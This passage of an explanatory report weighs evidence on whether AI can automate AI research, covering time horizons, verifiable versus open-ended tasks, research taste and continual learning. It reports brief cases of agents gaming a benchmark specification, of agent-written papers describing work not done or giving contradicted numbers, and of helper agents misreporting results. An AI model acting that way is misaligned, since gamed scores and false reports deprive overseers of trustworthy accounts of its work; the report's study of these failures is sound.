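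Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to argue that METR's horizons are a misleading measure of AI's ability to do research. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools.

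For comparison, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on METR's tests, using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real-work horizon, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real-work horizon. He also calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real-work horizons by a factor of more than 100.

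Naam is right that data on real research are more relevant to automated research than a test made up mostly of self-contained software tasks. METR has never claimed that the two are equivalent. It noted in its 2025 summary that models with rapidly growing horizons could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, and its researchers have since been studying how test results relate to real-world impact. Naam acknowledges this, and also that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a gap between test results and real work. Because they made their prediction on METR's scale, a shorter horizon on real work does not by itself show that the prediction was wrong.

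A large gap also does not necessarily mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would lag test results by about 20 months if both improve at the same rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. If so, the delay would grow too.

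The evidence for a growing gap is weaker at 50%. In March, METR's leading value of at least 16 hours was about 19 times the 50 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data. In October, a 40-hour week was about 18 times the OpenAI estimate of 2.2 hours. The comparison mixes models from different companies and two of METR's task suites, so it can't rule out a moderate change in the gap. It suggests that OpenAI's agents are learning to complete longer tasks at about the expected rate, but are improving much more slowly at completing short tasks reliably.

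A study by Epoch AI supports Naam's broader point about real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania cited Naam's chart in reply to a critic who used METR's trend to argue that very advanced AI is close. The choice of horizon affects estimates of how close it is more than the choice of doubling time does, since starting from 16 minutes instead of a working week adds about seven doublings. However, much of that difference comes from comparing an 80% horizon with a 50% one.

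### What would each scenario predict?

The following table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of four months. The other rates are invented. In the stalled scenario, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In the accelerated scenario, progress becomes one and a half times as fast and stays at that rate. In the self-sustaining scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

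| Scenario | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 160 hours | 270 hours | 16 months |
| On-trend | 320 hours | 2,600 hours | 4 months |
| Accelerated | 910 hours | 20,000 hours | 2.7 months |
| Self-sustaining | 420 hours | 17,000 hours | 1.7 months |

After one year, METR probably could not distinguish on-trend from self-sustaining progress, because the difference between 320 and 420 hours is well within its margin of error. After two years, the accelerated and self-sustaining scenarios have similar horizons and differ only in their sequence of doubling times, so a forecaster would need several measurements from the same set of tasks to tell them apart.

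The latest figures make a stall up to autumn 2026 unlikely, at least on software tasks that are easy to check. They are consistent with on-trend progress if the trend is the pace since 2024. The length of tasks AI can complete is growing about twice as fast as it did before 2024, but this is weak evidence that AI has accelerated its own development, because the change began in 2024 and even in early 2025 studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers.

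Future measurements will be harder to obtain. Timing one person on each of 30 tasks that take 400 hours each would require 12,000 hours, or six working years. METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of human time, which are least certain for the longest tasks. Companies can collect data on real work more easily, because their researchers already delegate tasks to AI. To make the trend meaningful, they could set aside a fixed sample of those tasks and give it to each new model.

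## Does progress extend beyond tasks that can be checked automatically?

A *verifiable task* is one whose result a computer can easily check, for instance by running tests or measuring speed. Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are verifiable, but much of AI research is not, because somebody has to judge whether a question was worth asking or whether a result matters. AI systems now do very well on many verifiable research tasks, but they have mostly failed in public tests of open-ended research so far.

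### Why verifiable tasks advance first

Automatic checking helps during training because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A company can collect millions of rewards if a computer measures how fast a rewritten program runs. To reward good research questions, the company would need to have experts read each proposal or wait months to see what came of it.

Checking also helps during the work. An agent that is speeding up a program can time it after every change, keep the changes that help and undo the others. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the job correctly 12% of the time. If a test catches every error and the agent can try each step up to three times, it succeeds 98% of the time.

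Ryan Greenblatt describes both effects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He distinguishes tasks that an agent can check for itself, tasks that only its trainers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Predicting the result of an experiment that the trainers have already run is an example of the second kind. Greenblatt thinks that AI does far better on tasks it can check itself than on the other two kinds, and that its performance differs less between those two. If so, companies can't close most of the gap just by scoring more kinds of work in training, because agents also need a way to tell whether they are making progress.

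The need for new ideas is a separate obstacle. Software that runs many processes at once or depends on clever algorithms is hard to build through a series of small improvements. Greenblatt therefore expects agents to do best on tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas.

### Which parts of AI research have a clear test?

The table combines Greenblatt's examples with decisions that people still make at AI companies.

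| Part of AI research | How somebody could check it |
|---|---|
| Making the code for a specified experiment run faster | Compare its speed and output with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building a well-specified internal tool | Run tests |
| Improving the instructions and tools that a model works with | Measure its score on a good, cheap benchmark |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Run expensive experiments, since some changes also affect the model's quality |
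| Building training environments and datasets | Inspect samples, though flaws are hard to spot |
| Designing an experiment that would settle a question | Ask experts |
| Choosing a question, or judging whether a result matters | Ask experts, or wait to see what later work makes of it |

Greenblatt says that not much current AI research fits neatly into the top three rows, because most of it requires either expensive experiments or some judgement about which idea to try and what the results mean. If AI became excellent at only the top three rows, he would expect a moderate speedup, but companies would soon run into another bottleneck.

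### Results on verifiable tasks

Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thinks would take people 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents to keep going or tidy their code. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large proprietary program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features.

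From this and other demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times as long. The horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter, and he predicted that it would still be hours or days at the end of the year. He did not name the projects and judged the results himself, so other people can't easily check these estimates. Still, they helped persuade him that full automation by the end of 2028 was almost twice as likely as he had thought.

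He also gave agents an AI research task with easily checked results, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. Even with easy checking, the task required finding good ideas and judging which to pursue. The agents were poor at both and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

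Agents make much larger gains when the starting point leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark collects the results in a May 2026 essay (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast that November, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup doubled about every two and a half months. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

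This doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Large training runs are so expensive that engineers have probably already removed most of the obvious waste from their code. The human figure covers at most one working day, so it isn't a limit on what people can do.

Clark's essay also collects scores on several research-skill benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Latest score in the essay |
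|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a published paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small language models to do better on given tests | None given | 25 to 28% (April 2026), against 51% for human-trained versions |

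Of the benchmarks in the table, PostTrainBench most closely resembles the work AI companies do on their own models. Its human comparison is demanding because skilled researchers at leading companies trained the versions that scored 51%. But every benchmark in the table supplies the goal and an automatic way to measure success, so even perfect scores would not show whether AI could choose its own goals.

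High scores can also hide weaknesses. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to CORE-Bench after models had mastered it. They argue that measuring only accuracy misses other aspects of performance, such as whether agents take shortcuts, work reliably and cope with unfamiliar cases.

An agent may also satisfy a test in ways the test's designers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to reduce the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing solution, which took 1.98 seconds, so the testers let them start from a slower one. The newer Claude Fable 5 did best, but it also gamed the specification. A score can therefore safely replace judgement only if somebody has closed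 the loopholes in the test.

### Agents on open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of open-ended AI research. Earlier projects had submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance is an unreliable measure of quality. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

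Kirgis and colleagues instead took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Agents worked on the questions without seeing the papers and couldn't look up the answers. Original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. The team calls this a *shadow evaluation*.

The two questions were how to control the personality a chatbot adopts and how to detect when data in a table differ from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and separate computing power for experiments. It used OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents.

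The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a substantial new contribution, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what the agents had found.

The agents did the engineering without help, except that the team had to fix a bug in OpenClaw. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in the computers they were using. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The literature reviews also impressed the graders, who thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

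The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. They found several related failures:

- *Settling too early.* The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The data agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using tests too weak to justify giving up.
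- *Failing to start again.* After its detectors failed, the data agent argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, and wrote a paper about this negative result. One grader called the reasoning "proof by example".
- *Using criticism badly.* AI reviewers found many of the faults that the graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.
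- *Leaving resources unused.* R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, even though its own reviewer had just rejected the paper.
- *Forgetting instructions.* Both papers were over the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore.

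Only some of these are failures of taste. Better software around the model could enforce a page limit or prevent an agent from stopping early. It is less clear that software could make an agent recognise that a whole approach has failed and think of a better one. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their system after pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

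### What can two cases show?

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If agents could produce an acceptable paper for half of all such questions, they would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. The two rejections alone are strong evidence only against a success rate above about 78%. The logs provide more evidence because they show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions.

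The test also had no human control group working to the same six-day deadline, and the original authors spent far longer on their papers. A person might have produced a weak paper in six days too. But the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices and reasoning rather than the number of experiments, and the agents did not use all the resources they had.

Several features of the test may have made the result look worse. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. The OpenClaw bug forced the data agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent five times, and they lost some context with each restart. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report in Nature, includes an outside view that a stricter system around the model would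 have solved some of the problems.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses before testing any at scale. It also failed to make a new contribution, so OpenClaw alone probably did not cause the original result.

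The team planned further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the team was seeking special access. No results from those tests appear to have been published by early December 2026, and companies have released several stronger models since July.

Other recent tests suggest that the difficulty remains. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted their records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception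 in their agents' final papers. Some helper agents had misreported results, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five cases.

Two tests of AI research itself give similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in November. The agents had 12 hours, powerful chips, and the freedom to design their own experiments and measures of success. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's new test, InnovationEval.

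### Can cheap trials replace taste?

Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts that it needs to. He compares most AI research to building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Occasionally somebody has an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI could therefore keep improving itself without much creativity, although more slowly than if it had original ideas.

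Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot. When he used agents for AI safety research, their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He often compensated by making them work much more thoroughly, though much of the extra work had little value. With this approach, they completed parts of simple projects that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks.

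*Does AI speed up research?* is more sceptical about adding trials. It estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but that running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. It compares the agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. This fits METR's finding that when agents worked on speeding up the training of a small language model, their gains soon levelled off.

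How far trial and error can replace taste depends mainly on what each experiment costs. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an AI's. If each experiment costs $10, a success costs $50 with the expert's ideas and $500 with the AI's, a difference that cheaper labour could easily cover. If each experiment costs $100,000, a success costs $500,000 with the expert's ideas and $5 million with the AI's. Greenblatt similarly says that an AI that used expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts would in effect have taste at least as good as theirs. He thought this was at least several years away at the rate of progress he saw in early 2026.

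Poor ideas also make results harder to trust. Suppose every idea that works passes an experimental test, but so do 5% of those that don't. If the company tested 50 of the expert's ideas, ten good ones and two bad ones would pass, so 83% of the apparent successes would be real. If it tested 50 of the AI's ideas, one good one and two or three bad ones would pass, so only about 29% would be real. The company could repeat the promising experiments, but it would need a larger budget or someone who can judge which results to doubt.

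### Is AI's taste improving?

Greenblatt suspects that taste depends mainly on pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, unless companies also use reinforcement learning in the relevant field. He estimates that pretraining improves at perhaps a third to a half of the overall pace of AI progress. He also thought pretraining progress might speed up in 2026, and that taste could then improve quickly.

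There are some signs that it does. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test Anthropic ran on real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step over the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Choosing the next step tests judgement, but it is a much smaller decision than choosing a project. Carrying out both steps to see which one worked would also be more convincing than relying on judges' preferences.

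In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well models choose research questions separately from how well they design studies. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, then had AI graders and doctoral students compare the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The graders did not know which were which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 produced designs the graders preferred to his. The graders still found the models' questions much less valuable than his.

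This result comes from politics, not AI research, but it suggests that taste consists of several skills that may improve at different rates. Designing a convincing study may be easier to learn than choosing a good question because the rules of good design are clearer. The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were good, and a company can't easily use experts' opinions as a training reward when the experts disagree. Hall and Myers also mention a claim by P-Zero that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. P-Zero's claim is about AI research, a cleaner setting where judgement may be easier to measure and therefore to train.

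AI reviewers could eventually provide the missing reward for training agents, if they can reliably recognise good work. In the shadow evaluations, they rejected nearly all the agents' drafts and correctly identified many of their faults, which suggests that AI may judge research better than it produces it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so reviewers that rejected everything would have done just as well.

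Evidence from inside companies is mixed. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Both could be true if people supply the judgement while agents do everything else faster.

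### Evidence that would decide between the two views

A larger set of shadow evaluations would help most. If agents failed on 20 questions in a row, their success rate would probably be below about 14%. Graders could also read a mix of agent papers and human papers written to the same six-day deadline, without knowing which were which. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether open-ended research is catching up.

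Testers could find out whether running more experiments can replace research taste by giving the same agents one, ten and 100 times the budget for experiments. They would have to make the agents spend the money, since the shadow evaluation agents left more than half of their credit unused. If the quality of the research kept rising with the budget, taste would matter less than critics think. If quality soon levelled off, further improvement would require better models.

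A third experiment could have some AI agents carry out plans chosen by experts, and some experts carry out plans chosen by agents. If the agents did well and the experts did badly, the agents' main weakness would be choosing plans.

AI companies could also trace the improvements in a finished model to their sources. Clark's argument would be stronger if most of the gains came from cheap experiments that agents could run in large numbers than if they came from a few expensive, risky projects that people chose.

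### How the gap would change in each scenario

| Scenario | Verifiable research | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Gains shrink as agents use up the easy improvements | Hardly improves between generations of models, even with bigger budgets |
| On-trend | Agents do more of the work, but each gain takes more trials | Improves slowly, and people still choose most questions |
| Accelerated | Agents do nearly all of it, and companies run many more useful experiments | People choose questions and agents spend weeks or months answering them |
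| Self-sustaining | Gains continue after the easy improvements are gone | Agents choose questions as well as experts do, or experiments become so cheap that bad choices hardly matter |

Rapid gains on verifiable tasks could occur in all four scenarios, at least for a while, so further records on tasks like Anthropic's training code would barely change the scenarios' odds. Agents' failure on open-ended questions in 2026 is some evidence that AI research was not yet self-sustaining, but it is compatible with the other three scenarios. If experts began to accept most of the papers that agents write on new questions, a stall would become much less likely. If experts kept rejecting most of these papers while AI progress stayed well above its old pace, that would support Clark's view that research can speed up greatly without much taste.

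## Does automated research require AI that learns on the job?

Human researchers develop much of their judgement on the job. When an approach fails, they work out why and spot the same problem earlier next time. AI models do most of their learning before release, so an agent could make the same mistake on its hundredth project as on its first.

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a separate training run. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) defines it more loosely as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. An agent that keeps good notes might meet that definition. Others reserve the term for changes to a model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds.

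### The third week of a project

Suppose an agent is looking for ways to train a small model faster. In the first week, it finds three changes that help in short runs but not in long ones. In the third week, it considers a fourth that probably has the same flaw. How much it can use the earlier results depends on how its developers store its experience.

| Method | What the agent has in week three | Main weakness |
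|---|---|---|
| Long context (the text a model can take into account at once) | Full records of the three failures, if they still fit | Longer contexts need more memory, and models may use them less well |
| Notes in files | A line such as "check gains in longer runs" | The notes hold only what the agent thought to write down |
| Retrieval of past work | Logs of experiments that resemble the new one | The search may miss the right log or return irrelevant ones |
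| The next training run | Nothing yet | The lesson arrives months later, if the company trains on the logs |
| Weight updates during the project | A model that the failures have already changed | The updates may damage other skills |

A person who had run the three experiments might distrust the fourth change without looking anything up. An agent with notes could reach the same conclusion, but only if it recognised that one of them applied to that change.

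Deployed systems rely on the first four methods. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, describes their continual learning as entirely explicit, meaning software around the model collects text files and inserts them into its context. This can produce clumsy results, such as Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

### The case that learning is necessary

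The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that AI needs continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel attributes large companies' limited use of AI to abilities the models lack rather than to old-fashioned managers.

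Patel doubts that notes can replace those abilities. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. He thinks AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if each session had to start from the previous session's files.

Companies could instead try to teach models every skill before release. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this requires tasks that are easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that an agent can attempt them many times from the same starting point. A thousand copies of an agent can do this with a programming task, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would block them. He thinks this helps explain why AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary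 websites and software, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Building a business or winning a court case is even harder to practise, since each attempt takes months and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed.

Models need this much practice because, by Patel's estimate, they learn about a millionth as much from each training example as people do. Agents can repeat cheap experiments many times, but a company can afford only a few full-scale training runs, so a model that learns this little from each example would miss the lessons from those runs.

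Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argued that companies would have little reason to pay for environments that train models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, as they were doing, if they were close to an AI that could learn such skills on the job. This is suggestive, but companies might buy the environments to sell better products in the meantime. The training could also be a step towards AI that learns on the job. Patel later described it as a way to make agents competent enough to start gaining real experience.

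### Could long contexts and notes be enough?

Patel also gives the AI companies' reply, which starts from the common claim that new employees take six months or more to become useful. If a model's context could hold six months of work, the model could learn what an employee learns without any change to its weights.

Memory is one obstacle to keeping months of research in a model's context. In Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as an example, each token (a word or part of a word) in the context takes up 320 kilobytes. If six months of research came to 100 million tokens, the context would fill 32 terabytes, more than 200 times the size of the model. Training is far more compact, storing an average of 0.075 bits per token. Newer designs need less memory for context, and Patel does not think model design is the main barrier.

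A more serious doubt is whether models can use such a long record well. Patel cites Amodei's remark that performance may fall when a model trained on short contexts runs on long ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning within a context probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. If so, an agent could learn a codebase's quirks from its context but might struggle to learn a new way of thinking about a problem.

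The saxophone comparison probably understates how much notes can help in research. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, while researchers already write down their methods, code and results so that others can continue their work. An agent can also read a long project record in minutes. A laboratory that replaced its whole staff every week, with each group leaving detailed notes, could still run a long series of similar experiments. It would find it much harder to develop a new theory that nobody had yet managed to explain clearly.

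Mowshowitz's own experience suggests that the user's learning can also substitute for the AI's. Once the technology is good enough and he works out how to make AI do something, he considers the problem solved. Every later run benefits from what he learned. This works well for tasks that recur, such as preparing a dataset, but less well for a research question that comes up once.

Better memory would not fix every failure either, because agents sometimes show poor judgement about information they already have. In the six-day research test that AI as Normal Technology described, the agents could see their reviewers' criticisms but did not change their approach.

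### Could frequent retraining do the same job?

A company can record what its agents do at work and train the next model on it. Suppose it releases a new model every four months and stops collecting data a month before each release. A lesson then takes between one and five months to reach the agents, with an average of three. That is too slow for most current experiments but fast enough for later projects.

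When a model is retrained on a lesson that one agent learned, every copy of the new model benefits, whereas a person has to teach colleagues one at a time. This advantage could compensate for slow learning if the lessons are useful to many agents.

Patel reports that the code editor Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day. The model uses all of these requests to learn one thing, whether a user will accept an edit. A single research team produces far less data, and much of what its members need to know applies only to their own project. Patel had seen no deployed model that kept learning different things for different users.

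### Patel's answer after METR's report

The third reply is that automated research could itself produce AI that learns on the job. Patel adopted a version of this reply in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cited this finding and wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away.

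Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and that they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't be his video editor. He now thinks AI research is an exception because, like mathematics, it has many measurable goals. An AI that is good only at this research could find better learning algorithms, which tend to be useful far beyond the task that led to them. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation.

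AI research is also a job, so this seems to conflict with his claim in August that AI can't do whole jobs by passing notes between sessions. The two views are compatible if agents can find a better learning algorithm without doing everything a human researcher does.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can improve on without cheating. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he funded with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. It compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering and from generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do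 without expertise in other fields.

The study supports his claim that agents could improve pretraining, but the dispute is not about pretraining. Learning a new game quickly is closer to the learning an employee does. But a game can be restarted as often as necessary, which makes it grindable in Patel's sense. A model could become very good at new games and still be poor at learning from a three-month project that happens once.

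### Experiments on learning after training

Changing a model's weights is easy, but it is hard to teach the model something useful from a small amount of experience without damaging what it already knows, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material about a passage. They trained it on that material, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model answered about a third of the questions correctly before any training, and barely more after training on the passage alone. After reinforcement learning made the material it wrote more useful, it answered 47% correctly. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

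Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Ordinary training on new facts cut a model's score on a separate set of general questions by 89%. They also used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. This model learned the facts equally well, and its score on the general questions fell by 11%.

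An agent that stores what it learns in notes can also lose it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote its own notes. In one step it condensed about 18,000 tokens of notes to 122, and its accuracy dropped from 67% to 57%, below the 64% expected without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having the agent add and edit small entries instead of rewriting everything.

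These experiments show that the problem is tractable on a small scale. They used facts and short tasks, which are much easier to learn from than weeks of research in which the cause of a failure may be unclear.

Patel describes a method that might suit longer work, called *on-policy self-distillation*. After a long session, developers take two versions of the same model, the first with the whole session in its context and the second without it. The second version attempts a task, and the developers train it to match the predictions the first version would have made at each point. This method needs no automatic check of the result, and it gives the model feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. But it depends on the first version having drawn the right conclusions from the session, because the training would also pass on its mistakes.

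Patel's more speculative idea is that a model could build a simulation of its work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar by playing dozens of imagined games for each step in a real one. He thinks it would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with a new Atari game. A research project is much harder to simulate than a game, and an agent that could accurately predict the results of new experiments would rarely need to run them.

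### Announcements and demonstrations

Companies have claimed more about continual learning than they have shown. Transformer contrasts Patel's pessimism with Amodei's August 2025 statement that there was some evidence on continual learning. In October 2026, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presented Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but Sequoia's page is promotional and his claim does not show that the problem has been solved. *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* reports an MIT study suggesting that AI could work directly on the weights of neural networks, but this is also some way from an agent that improves at its job.

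*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no leading model can learn by updating its weights after deployment, but that this could change soon. Outsiders know less about unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public report cannot tell whether some form of continual learning contributed to the company's acceleration.

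### How to measure learning on the job

A time horizon doesn't measure learning on the job, because each test task starts afresh. A better indicator would be whether an agent's success on one codebase or research programme rises over several weeks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions trials that come closer to these conditions, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop with AI managers. But an AI manager's profits could rise because of the weather or a new supplier, so a trial of learning needs a control.

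Testers could give the same new tasks to two copies of one model, one that has worked on the project from the start and one that is new to it. Suppose the experienced copy succeeds on 40% of tasks in the first week and 55% in the eighth, while the success rate of new copies rises from 40% to 43% because the project has become better documented. Experience then accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points gained. If using that experience adds $2 to the cost of each task, each additional success costs about $17.

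They should then give the newcomer the experienced agent's notes. If the newcomer then performs as well as the experienced agent, notes are enough for this kind of work. The experienced agent should also try a different project, to see whether it has learned anything general, and repeat some old tasks, to check for forgetting. Its performance could also decline steadily. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents get worse over long tasks that build on their earlier work.

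| Scenario | What the trial would probably show |
|---|---|
| Stalled | Gains stop after a few days, and new models learn no faster than old ones |
| On-trend | Agents learn the details of a project, but little carries over to the next one |
| Accelerated | Notes and frequent retraining preserve most useful lessons, while people supply the rest |
| Self-sustaining | Gains carry over between projects and copies, or retraining is so fast that agents hardly need to learn at work |

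Among the scenarios, a strong result would count most against a stall. It would also make self-sustaining progress more likely, because agents could improve between training runs and each cycle of the feedback loop would be shorter. A weak result would be harder to interpret, since people can provide the continuity that agents lack.

If 30% of research work depends on experience that only people can build up, and AI makes the other 70% five times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole would run about 2.3 times as fast. Progress would probably speed up by less than that, but could still speed up. Anthropic's case looks similar. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on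 its own, but that development could accelerate further. With the same 30% left to people, however, even infinitely fast AI could make research only 3.3 times as fast. To go beyond that, agents would have to take over some of the work that depends on experience, whether by learning on the job or in some other way.

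## How much faster do AI systems make AI researchers?

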